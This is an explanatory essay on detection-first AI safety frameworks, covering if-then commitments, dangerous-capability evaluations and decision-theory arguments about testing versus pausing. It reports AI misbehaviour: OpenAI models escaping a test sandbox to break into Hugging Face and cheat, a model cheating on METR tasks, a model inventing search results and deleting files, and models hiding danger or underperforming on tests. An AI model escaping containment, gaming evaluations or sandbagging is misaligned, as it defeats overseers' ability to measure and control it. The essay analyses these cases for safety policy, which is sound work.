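# The case for a detection-first AI safety strategy under deep uncertainty

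## What is a detection-first strategy, and what criticism does it answer?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do not fully know what a new model will be able to do until they have trained it. A model learns its skills from data, and some of those skills surprise its developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, deal with this uncertainty in broadly the same way, through a detection-first strategy. They continue building models, test them for abilities that could enable severe harm, and add costly safeguards or stop only when the tests show a need.

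Each company sets out its version in a safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the company must act, for example by guarding the model more closely or withholding it from the public. The tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The strategy is appealing partly because people can support it without agreeing on the odds of disaster. Experts disagree about those odds and about how to estimate them, a condition known as deep uncertainty, but they may still agree on what to do if a model turns out to have a particular ability.

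### One commitment, step by step

Safety frameworks are built from if-then commitments. Each is a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that the developer will delay if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, worked through an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He created the example himself to keep any company's commercial or legal concerns out of it.

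Few people know how to make a biological or chemical weapon. Karnofsky cites one estimate, from testimony to Congress, that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from its published genome, and far fewer would want to. A model that could guide anyone through the work, using photographs of a failed step to suggest what to try next, would remove the barrier of expertise.

Karnofsky therefore puts the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, at an AI's ability to give a malicious person enough advice to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, "substantial" means something like more than 10 percent, and the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but gives the 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19 as one point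 of reference.

The developer now has to find out whether a model is near the tripwire. A decisive test would recruit such people, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine and textbooks, and count how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run this test, because success would mean a released weapon, so developers use approximations. Volunteers can attempt the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless stand-in. A human expert can play a future model and advise novices over Slack, which shows where advice helps most and produces transcripts that researchers can turn into automated questions. The cheapest approximation, and the most common in 2024, is a set of chemistry and biology questions.

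The cheap tests are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but a good score doesn't show that a model would be one. Even a bad score means little unless the testers tried hard to bring out the model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. Poor elicitation is one cause of false negatives, results that miss a dangerous capability the model has. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, for example when it has memorised similar questions.

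Because the tests are rough, developers set the alarm to go off below the capability level they consider dangerous. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer. Karnofsky quotes figures from Anthropic's first policy, under which the company would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the scale of training, and aimed for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase. If the estimates held, a model just below the alarm level at one test would still be below the danger level at the next.

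A positive result is therefore any result showing that a model has reached a threshold, or that the developer cannot rule this out. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework, because the model's results in preliminary tests were so strong. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it paused some of its work.

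Once the alarm has gone off in Karnofsky's example, the "then" clause lets the developer offer the model only in ways that leave a determined person reliably unable to get weapons advice from it. The developer may also keep the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. To check the safeguards on use, a developer can hire a "red team" to attack them, and count them as sufficient only if the team fails. This standard was hard to meet in 2024, when testers could use certain patterns of dialogue to get existing models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

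If the developer cannot meet both parts, it must not deploy or store the model until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this likely means pausing further development once warning signs appear. A pause can halt training, internal use or release, and a policy may treat these differently. Under OpenAI's first framework, the company could not release a model to the public if it still scored "high" after safeguards, but could develop it further. If the model still scored "critical", the company had to stop developing it as well.

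### Ability, behaviour and alignment

Karnofsky's example involves a malicious user and an obedient model. Other dangers come from the model's own behaviour and need a different kind of test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from behaviour evaluations, which measure what it tends to do, such as whether it pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it or resists being shut down. Behaviour evaluations are called alignment evaluations in the paper and propensity evaluations elsewhere. Measuring a model's behaviour does not align it, because alignment means changing the model so that it pursues what its developers and users intend.

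Dangerous ability and bad behaviour do not always occur together. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from a Washington think tank, gives the examples of a model that obediently helps a malicious user do harm and one that breaks rules in an attempt to be helpful. A July 2026 incident involved both dangerous ability and bad behaviour. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an isolated environment when they found a way onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, for information that would help them cheat on the test. The break-in was evidence of the models' abilities, and also of their behaviour, because they were supposed to take the test inside the closed environment. Someone could know both facts and still not know how to train a model that would have stayed inside.

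Shevlane and colleagues propose a rule of thumb: treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. The reason to start with capability is that if a model lacks those abilities, nobody has to settle the harder question of whether it is misaligned or will be misused.

Beth Barnes, who led the testing group ARC Evals (later the non-profit METR), made the same point with an experiment in a 2023 talk. Her team gave language models the tools to run code on a server and tested them on some of the tasks involved in copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. One task was to add a small feature to the program that gave the model its tools. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, among the most capable public models at the time, searched a file, got a blank result, and then summarised matches that did not exist. It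 also tended to delete all the files on the server. The model failed because it was too confused to replicate, not because it refused, and Barnes gave no other reason for feeling safe. She expected that once models could do such things, the argument for safety would have to rest on their good behaviour.

Detection seems unreliable when it depends on tests. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent a shutdown. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change its behavior only during the test.

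### From a talk to company policy

Barnes's case for testing rested on a guess that if a company caused a catastrophe, it would probably do so without intending to. The company would either wrongly believe its system was safe, or know the risk and go ahead because it expected a rival to do something just as dangerous. A good test corrects the mistaken belief. A test precise enough to write into an agreement also eases the pressure to compete, since each company can see that the others have accepted the same limit.

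Shevlane and 20 co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes turned this into a procedure. They list nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation. Before a large training run, the developer tests earlier or smaller models and tries to forecast what the large one will do. It tests again at intervals during the run. A sufficiently worrying result warrants delaying or pausing the run. The developer can then study the cause, change its training methods, or settle for a weaker model. If the developer releases the model, it does so gradually, with more testing and monitoring as access widens.

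Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and by mid-2024 Google DeepMind had its Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks differed in how firmly they tied safeguards to capability levels. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on those for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, and attached required safeguards to each. Google DeepMind named its capability levels but would decide case by case which safeguards each one required. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 11 companies besides Anthropic have adopted such frameworks, and that legislators in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

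The pattern has since loosened. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in a February 2026 rewrite, and the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July opens with recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI has recently argued for something stricter. On 30 November 2026, it proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards *before* they cross each further capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor their systems well enough (reported in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*).

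### The criticism

A framework organised around capability tests can show how dangerous a model is, but it contains no method for making the model safe. An early version of this criticism came from a reader of Shevlane's paper, who called it terrifying. The reader understood the plan as building things that might be extremely dangerous and checking afterwards how much damage they had done. At best, the reader thought, this was an audit in which any finding meant that the developer had already made a terrible mistake. Another reader replied that strong enough capability tests, run during training and enforced by governments, would more or less suffice to prevent dangerous training runs. That is true, but it relies on enforcement, and preventing a training run does not help solve the alignment problem.

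The complaint is strongest against the "then" clause. For the weapons adviser, Karnofsky can name filters, refusals and locked-down weights as Y. For a model that might act against its developers, Y would have to include good evidence that it won't. In its first policy, Anthropic conceded that compliance with the higher levels might require research breakthroughs, because affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it left the levels from ASL-4 upward largely undefined and hoped to fill them in later. So for the most serious dangers, the commitment had an "if" and a promise to pause, but the required safeguards were largely unspecified.

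Some critics go further and say that measurement has replaced alignment work by drawing away the people and money it needed. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 forum post by Karnofsky, one commenter described a division of labour in which evaluation groups would supply the "ifs" and policy people in government would supply the "thens". He guessed that about 60 percent of the AI safety community's talent and funding had moved to plans of that kind. Others disagreed. One pointed to continuing work on misalignment, such as that of the research group Redwood. A METR employee said that only two or three colleagues had left full-time technical safety jobs to join. A critic responded by naming fourteen staff members who had long been part of the safety community and who, he thought, would otherwise have worked on something related. Nobody in the exchange had figures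 for the whole field.

The defenders never claimed that tests were enough. Shevlane and colleagues call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warn that too much faith in results could lead companies to release risky models under a false sense of security. Companies have also widened their practice to include alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes testing alignment and closely monitoring behaviour when the company deploys a model internally. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap with goals for both alignment and security, but these are not hard commitments. So a narrower criticism still applies, which is that the alignment work companies do did not come from the original if-then framework.

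Different people defend different parts of the position labelled "detection-first", and they do not all want the same thing from it. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, favours such policies partly because they make a pause more likely, but denies that voluntary ones can replace regulation. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal; he wanted companies to feel pressure to build safeguards, and regulators to have practices to borrow that had already been tried. The METR employee hoped, among other things, that alarming incidents would come to light and be properly analysed.

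Together they offer four replies to the criticism. Evaluations provide time and information, and the value of that information is how much it should improve later decisions. They may catch a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger in time to act on it. They support staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model gradually and learns from each stage before the next. And they give regulators a trigger that someone outside the company can check.

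Critics answer that detection protects no one unless developers pause when a test comes back positive. They add that a pause achieves little unless alignment research keeps pace with what the tests find.

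## Why measure first when nobody knows how large the danger is?

The best argument for testing first is that people who disagree about the danger can all have reason to want the test. A test lets a developer postpone part of the debate over how likely the danger is, as long as the result will change what happens next.

Ronald Howard, a decision theorist at Stanford, worked out in 1966 how to put a price on information by estimating how much it should improve a decision. Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* illustrates the theory with a 10 percent chance of heavy rain and a $500 suit. Going out without an umbrella has an expected cost of $50. If an umbrella costs $20, buying one is sensible, but a perfect forecast would save that $20 nine times out of ten, so it would be worth paying up to $18 for. Someone who would buy the umbrella whatever the forecast would gain nothing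 from it. In the same way, even an accurate dangerous-capability evaluation has no value as a guide to action if the developer will do the same thing after either result.

### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer has trained a model that is either safe or dangerous. Continuing to develop and release it is worth +10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and stopping is worth 0. A test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous. Before the test, the probability that the model is dangerous is *p*.

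Without a test, continuing has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. This is negative when *p* is above about 9 percent, so the developer should continue below that figure and stop above it.

A developer who tests first continues only if the model passes. A safe model passes 90 percent of the time, which adds 9(1 − *p*). A dangerous model passes 10 percent of the time, which subtracts 10*p*. The total is 9 − 19*p*. Testing is therefore better than continuing untested when *p* is above about 1 percent, and better than stopping when *p* is below about 47 percent.

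Suppose an optimist puts *p* at 2 percent and a pessimistic colleague puts it at 40. Without a test, the optimist would continue, expecting +7.8, and the pessimist would stop, because she expects −34 from continuing. The optimist values testing at 8.6 and the pessimist values it at 1.4, so both prefer it to what they would otherwise have done, even though their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 20.

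If *p* is 20 percent, testing is worth 5.2. Without the test, the developer's best choice is to stop, which is worth 0, so the information is also worth 5.2. A perfect test would be worth 8. Information from the 90 percent test is worth most, about 7.3, when *p* is near 9 percent, because continuing and stopping are then about equally good without a test.

### Why the width of the range matters

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy for the research institute RAND, uses "deep uncertainty" to cover missing probabilities as well as disagreement about how actions lead to outcomes or how good or bad those outcomes would be. A strategy designed for one best guess is likely to fail under those conditions, so the study recommends looking for a *robust* strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many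 plausible futures.

Lempert and his co-authors measure this with regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves and what the best available strategy would have achieved in the same circumstances. By this measure, the test in the example is appealing even when *p* is unknown. For any *p* up to about 53 percent, testing and obeying the result is never more than 1 point worse than the best option, while stopping at once can be as much as 10 points worse and continuing without testing about 48.

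But the two colleagues have to agree about the other numbers. Suppose the pessimist assigns a dangerous model a value of −1,000. Testing is then worth 9 − 109*p*, and it is the best choice only when *p* is between about 0.1 and 8 percent. Someone who puts *p* at 10 percent should now stop without testing, because even a one-in-ten chance of missing the danger is too high. So the breadth of the range is a good answer to people who disagree about how likely a disaster is, but a much weaker one to people who think it would be far worse than their colleagues suppose. The disagreement about AI is partly about how bad a disaster would be.

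### Deciding the response in advance

Robust strategies are usually adaptive, meaning that they change as information comes in. For example, a firm might try a product in one city before selling it nationally, or a company might test an AI model before releasing it. But Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers may pretend to be flexible to put off a hard choice, hoping that time will solve the problem or that somebody else will inherit it.

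Planners guard against this by deciding in advance how to respond. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for doing so and applies it to Dutch water management. Planners first define success, which in the Dutch case meant no floods and enough fresh water for the next 100 years. They estimate when each possible measure will stop being good enough, called its adaptation tipping point. They then choose signposts, which are the quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which a measure chosen beforehand begins. The finished plan lists what the government should do now, including whatever keeps later options open, and what can wait until a trigger is reached.

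One case study is the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for large parts of the Netherlands. By a preliminary estimate, the existing arrangements would last about 30 years, and improvements could add about 10. After that, the Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea and raise the dikes around it, or keep the lake where it is and build much larger pumps. The planners don't need to know now how fast the sea will rise, and a roughly correct range of dates for the tipping point is enough.

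A safety framework has similar parts. Evaluation scores are the signposts, the alarm level is the trigger, and the danger level is the tipping point. The safety buffer is supposed to leave enough time to prepare the next measure. The comparison is weakest for the measures themselves. Dutch engineers know how to build dikes and pumps, but nobody yet has an equivalent for a model that might act against its developers. Sea level rise can also be seen decades ahead, whereas dangerous AI capabilities may come with less warning, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

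Deciding in advance how to respond to the findings can also win support for measurement from people on opposing sides. Lempert and colleagues give the example of an environmental assessment before a construction project, which both sides are most likely to support if they all believe its findings will decide whether the project goes ahead. Karnofsky makes the same case for if-then commitments in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment. People who think an AI weapons adviser could arrive at any moment can expect the commitment to produce serious safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come can expect to pay for little more than the tests.

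Karnofsky thinks testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and that some people who consider the risk huge and imminent will find no framework of this kind cautious enough. He also limits the approach to dangers that one can sensibly try to prevent. Harms that build up through many small incidents may be easier to notice and correct as they occur. Some preparations are useful under many different assumptions. Strong security for a model's weights, for example, helps against several kinds of misuse, including some that nobody has thought of yet. An adaptive plan would include such measures among the things to do now, before any trigger.

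### Planning for alignment to be easy, hard or impossible

A developer may be as uncertain about the solution as about the danger. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, alignment needs little more than existing techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The main dangers are then misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are, and so must not build it.

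Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three scenarios. It described a "portfolio" of research that would be useful in each, and made finding out which scenario is true one of its top priorities. Half of the portfolio is techniques for making models safer, and the other half is ways to tell how safe they are. In the optimistic scenario, measurement would confirm that the techniques work. In the pessimistic scenario, the techniques would keep failing, and Anthropic could use the measurements as evidence to persuade others to stop. In a "near-pessimistic" case, the company would want AI progress halted while everyone worked on safety.

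Measuring first applies the idea of value of information to a whole research programme, and it explains why a company that fears advanced AI might build it. Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that convincing evidence of danger would have to come from large models. If that is right, a developer that stays far behind the frontier learns little about the most serious problems or how to address them.

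The same document contains a serious problem for this argument. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If its safety methods succeeded, it expected its models to seem aligned even on very hard tests, which could mean either that alignment was easy or that the models were pretending to be aligned. It thought these cases would be nearly impossible to tell apart without interpretability, the attempt to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, and very difficult even with it. The company therefore said it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had good evidence that it wasn't.

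Suppose, in the example, that a share *h* of dangerous models always pass the test because they hide that they are dangerous. With *p* at 20 percent, the value of testing falls from 5.2 to 5.2 − 18*h*. If more than about 29 percent of dangerous models can hide, the developer would do better to stop without testing, even if the test is right nine times out of ten on the dangerous models that people have caught.

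Andy Matuschak raised a different objection in *Anthropic*, a page of his public notes, where he wrote that he found no discussion of incentives in the document. He thought the company, its founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, and that a claim that they would resist those reasons needed a long defence. He also found nothing about how other laboratories would respond to Anthropic's work. His objection applies to the example's use of "obey", which so far assumes that a positive result always leads to a stop.

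### If a positive result doesn't lead to a stop

With *p* at 20 percent, 26 percent of models test positive. Dangerous models account for 18 points of this and false alarms for 8. Continuing with all of them would be worth 0.18 × (−100) + 0.08 × 10, or −17.2. If only a share *q* of positive results leads to a stop, the strategy as a whole is worth 5.2 − 17.2(1 − *q*). If *q* is below about 70 percent, the developer would do better to stop at the beginning without running the test.

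The test let the two colleagues set aside their disagreement about the danger, but they will still disagree about how reliable the promise to stop needs to be. The optimist, who puts the danger at 2 percent, would have continued anyway, so for him any stop after a positive result is an improvement. The pessimist, who puts it at 40 percent, would have stopped, so she needs *q* to be above 96 percent before testing beats stopping. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, people who thought the danger was small lost very little, but those who thought it was large may have lost their reason to accept testing instead of stopping.

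Some commitments deliberately make *q* less than 1. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could have an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if someone who isn't complying is close to building more capable models. Without this clause, a careful company might hand the lead to a careless one.

A computer study of economic growth and pollution by Lempert and colleagues showed both the merit and the danger of such clauses. Their "Safety Valve" strategy limited emissions relative to economic output, but relaxed the limit if meeting it would cost more than 1 percent of GDP. It did well in most of the futures they examined. They then searched for the future in which it did worst. Cutting pollution there was so expensive that the strategy relaxed the limit, and the pollution caused waves of epidemics in the world's poorer countries. A strategy with looser limits that nobody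 could relax did better, even though it ruined those countries' economies. This future was extreme, since it assumed that later leaders of those countries cared nothing about health. Rigid limits also had a bad worst case. In another future, a strategy without the safety valve destroyed growth in the poorer countries to protect an environment that could have absorbed far more pollution.

Neither result is an estimate of how likely such a future is. But the study does show the need to check whether the conditions that trigger an escape clause tend to occur together with the danger. For AI they plausibly do, because a close race would trigger the clause and would also leave developers the least time to make a model safe.

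### If the developer pauses and then resumes

In practice, a positive result is more likely to lead to a temporary pause than to a permanent stop. Suppose that every positive result leads to a pause, which counts as −5, that the pause fixes a dangerous model with probability *r*, and that the developer then continues whether or not the fix worked. A catastrophe still counts as −100 in total, including any pause before it.

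Models that pass the test contribute 5.2, as before. False alarms now contribute 0.4, because the developer continues after the pause, though the pause reduces the benefit. Dangerous models that the test catches are worth +5 each if the pause fixes them and −100 if it doesn't. The total is −12.4 + 18.9*r*, where *r* is the probability that the pause fixes a dangerous model. The strategy therefore beats stopping at the beginning only if *r* is above about 66 percent, and beats stopping permanently after each positive result only if *r* is above 93 percent.

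These figures are demanding mostly because of the assumption that the developer resumes without checking. Suppose it tests the model again after the pause and stops for good if the result is still positive. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the strategy is worth about 2.9 + 3.3*r*. That is above zero even if the pause never fixes anything, and it beats a permanent stop once *r* is above about 69 percent. The strategy can therefore be worthwhile even when the developer is quite bad at repairing models, as long as it is good at noticing that a repair has failed.

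The independence of the two tests is a strong assumption, though. Developers may fix a model by training it until it gives acceptable answers on the kind of test it failed. If that training teaches the model to pass without removing the danger, the second test adds nothing and the requirement goes back to about 66 percent. This illustrates the critics' point about alignment, that a pause is worth having to the extent that someone uses it to find a real fix, or can at least tell a real fix from a change that only improves test results.

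### What a weaker test does to the comparison

The example so far uses a test that is right 90 percent of the time, but real evaluations may be less accurate. The table shows how the results change as accuracy falls, with *p* set at 20 percent in the last two columns.

| Accuracy of the test | Values of *p* for which testing is the best choice | Value of testing and obeying | Share of positives that must lead to a stop |
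|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% to 47% | 5.2 | 70% |
| 80% | 2% to 29% | 2.4 | 83% |
| 70% | 4% to 19% | −0.4 | Not even 100% is enough |
| 60% | 6% to 13% | −3.2 | Not even 100% is enough |

If the test is less than about 71 percent accurate, pausing at once is better than testing, even for a developer who obeys every result. Lower accuracy also quickly narrows the range in which people who disagree about the danger can still agree to test. At 70 percent accuracy, neither of the two colleagues wants the test, because the optimist would rather continue and the pessimist would rather stop.

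The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. A test that fails half of all safe models but misses only 1 percent of dangerous ones is worth 3.8, while a test that passes 90 percent of safe models but misses 40 percent of dangerous ones is worth −0.8. A safety buffer reduces misses but causes many false alarms, so the developer loses the benefit of many safe models. That large loss is usually worth accepting when a miss does ten times as much harm as a success does good.

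### Irreversible harm and the case for waiting

Pause advocates can draw on decision theory too. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness whose future value is uncertain. A developer can build later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. If more information is coming, preserving the land for now has extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, an irreversible commitment, and a chance to learn.

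In the example, at a *p* of 5 percent, someone who had to choose between continuing and stopping would continue, for a value of 4.5. If a test is available, waiting for the result raises the value to about 8, so the chance to learn is worth about 3.5. In a case this simple, option value and the value of information are equal. In general they differ, though *Information and the concept of option value* shows that the value of information bounds option value.

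Whether this favours testing or pausing depends on which step is irreversible. If it is release, a developer who tests first is doing what Arrow and Fisher's argument recommends. If it is training, the test comes too late, because a dangerous model could do its damage during internal use or the test itself. Such models affect the example in the same way as models that hide. The value is still 5.2 − 18*h*, but *h* now also includes dangerous models that cause a catastrophe before the developer has acted on a result. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and although nothing catastrophic followed, the incident suggests that testing carries its own risk.

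Waiting is valuable only if somebody learns something in the meantime. The example gives stopping a value of 0, which assumes that nobody does and so undervalues a pause during which researchers improve their methods. Suppose a pause before testing raised the accuracy of the test from 90 to 99 percent. With *p* at 20 percent, this would add about 2.5 to the expected value, so the pause would be worthwhile if the delay itself reduced the expected value by less than that. Anthropic's claim that the important lessons require frontier models amounts to a claim that a pause would teach researchers too little. A pause advocate can reply that today's models are already large enough to study and researchers are a long way from understanding them. The two sides disagree about how safety research works, and calculating option value can't resolve this.

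A pause can also cause irreversible losses. A careful developer that loses its lead to a careless one may not get it back. The usual example of irreversibility in economics is a fishing fleet, because an owner can't easily convert the boats to another use. The same reasoning gives business investors a reason to delay when they are uncertain, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how research on those investment decisions relates to the theory about wilderness. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to look carefully at which losses are permanent, but it doesn't automatically favour pausing.

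### The objection that too many things have to go right

Many people who want a pause distrust the detection-first strategy because a pause now seems to need fewer things to go right. Testing first works only if the evaluations work, they are relevant to the models that turn out to be dangerous, and people care about the results when those models arrive.

The example gives this objection some support. If *q* depends on three independent conditions, each needs a probability of about 89 percent for *q* to reach 70 percent, and few people would be that confident about any one of them. The conditions are probably not independent, since a company that takes dangerous capabilities seriously is also more likely to build good tests and act on them. All three are therefore more likely to hold for some developers and much less likely for others.

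A pause also works only if someone declares it, developers comply, and it lasts. If an attempted pause fails and developers continue without testing, the result is worth −12 in the example, the same as testing and then ignoring every result. A fair comparison therefore has to allow for both the pause and the promise to stop after a positive result failing. Testing is the better choice if that promise is more than about 70 percent as reliable as the pause would be. This means *q* would have to be above about 70 percent if a pause now were certain to hold, but only above about 35 percent if the pause had an even chance of holding.

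People who prefer testing can argue that a positive result makes it easier to stop a company than a general worry does, but people who prefer a pause can answer that by the time the result arrives, the company has spent the money, built the model and promised it to customers. Both effects are real, and the example doesn't show which is larger.

The two approaches are also easier to combine than the argument suggests. Governments could slow development now by capping the computing power used in training, and set low thresholds for further restrictions, so that even a clumsy attempt at deception would trigger them. They could then let selected laboratories exceed the cap for alignment experiments if tests showed that their earlier models behaved well. A missing or ambiguous result would leave the cap in place.

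## How much can an evaluation tell us?

The test in the invented example was assumed to be right nine times out of ten, but real evaluations have no known accuracy figure. To estimate one, a tester would need to run the test on models already known to be dangerous and count how many it caught. Hardly any such models exist, and nobody wants to build many more. Defenders who say that evaluations provide information therefore have to justify inferring a danger in the world from a model's score.

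### From a score to a danger

A developer may want to know whether its model could help criminals shut down a power company. The testers begin with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm and how. They can't attack a real power company, so they choose a proxy task, a harmless exercise that stands in for the attack. Next, they try to get the model's best performance on the task, which is called elicitation. Finally, they compare the score with the capability threshold and call the result positive or negative.

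Threat models mostly go wrong by leaving out threats. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that testers look only for dangers somebody has thought of. A language model also trained on genetic data might notice a biological threat that no human has noticed. And if AI systems take over much of AI research, people may no longer understand the work well enough to know which abilities to test.

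Proxy tasks can overstate or understate what a model could do in a real attack. If a model correctly answers 60 percent of a sample of questions from a standard cybersecurity set, it will probably answer about 60 percent of the rest. But real attacks aren't drawn from that set. They may be harder than the test questions, or they may allow an approach that the test ruled out.

METR's time horizon, the best-known proxy for general ability, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from late 2026, argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real work because a computer has to be able to grade them. It cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where models handled much shorter research tasks than extrapolations from METR's results would suggest. If this is right, the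 time horizon overstates what models can do in practice.

METR has a different problem at the top of the scale, where it is running out of tasks that are long enough. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Whether the model passed a 40-hour threshold would therefore have depended on the scoring rule. The right rule isn't obvious. Someone who wants to know whether a model can write good software should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about a model that gets round restrictions might think the cheating was the most informative part of the test.

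The most striking errors have come from poor elicitation. In the CyberSecEval 2 tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71 percent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer that took the first score as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

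Testers can never rule out that someone else could find a similar improvement. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart say testers must be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, a standard they could meet in principle. Testers can have advantages, such as a copy without safety training or the chance to train the model further on the dangerous task. They can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a hostile state, and they lose most of their advantages if somebody steals the model's weights. Models may also do badly on tests on purpose, whether on a person's instructions or by their own choice, as Anthropic warns in a 2026 risk report covered in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

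The standard is harder to apply when the worry is about the model acting for itself. The model is then the "attacker", and it may be better at using its own abilities than any tester is at bringing them out. Further training helps testers bring out abilities that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known software flaws, but it can't do much for an ability that no human has, because there are no examples to train on.

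Finally, someone has to decide which score counts as dangerous. Safety frameworks describe their thresholds in words, and experts can disagree about whether the same scores meet them. OpenAI judged that its GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its lower High threshold for biology and chemistry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the company's published safety report, doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating for biology but isn't confident in ruling it out. The scores were hard to interpret because the models did slightly worse than before on the tests for the High level and slightly better on those for the Critical level.

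Developers can deal with such doubts by acting whenever they cannot rule a capability out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. This rule is sensible for a cautious company, but current tests can't rule out very much, so "cannot rule out" could become the usual result as models improve. If the rule applied to every new model, it would do little to help developers decide which ones to worry about.

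### Why a positive result is stronger evidence

A model that does something in a test has shown that it can do it. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound on the model's abilities. Better elicitation can only raise the bound, and a threat the testers forgot doesn't lower it. The result may still be misleading if the proxy is easier than the real task or the model had seen the answers, but testers can check for both by writing new problems and reading what the model did.

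A positive result is weaker evidence when testers report it only because they couldn't rule out an ability. It can still be a good reason to act, but it doesn't establish that the model has the ability.

A negative result is reliable only if every step worked. Suppose that, in the invented example, the threat model, the proxy, the elicitation and the threshold each have an independent 90 percent chance of working on a dangerous model. The test catches 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of dangerous models. Suppose also that it gives a false alarm for 10 percent of safe models, and that the probability of danger before the test is 20 percent.

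A positive result raises that probability to about 62 percent. A negative result lowers it to about 8.7 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for the original test, which caught 90 percent of dangerous models. In the example, continuing is worthwhile only when the probability is below about 9 percent, so a negative result now barely justifies it. The value of running the test and following its result falls from 5.2 to about 0.3, so the test is hardly worth running for a developer who would otherwise stop, even though each of its four steps looks fairly reliable.

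Repeating a test doesn't help much, because a mistake in one of its steps usually affects every run. With the original scaffolding, GPT-4 Turbo could have attempted the buffer overflows a thousand times and still looked incapable.

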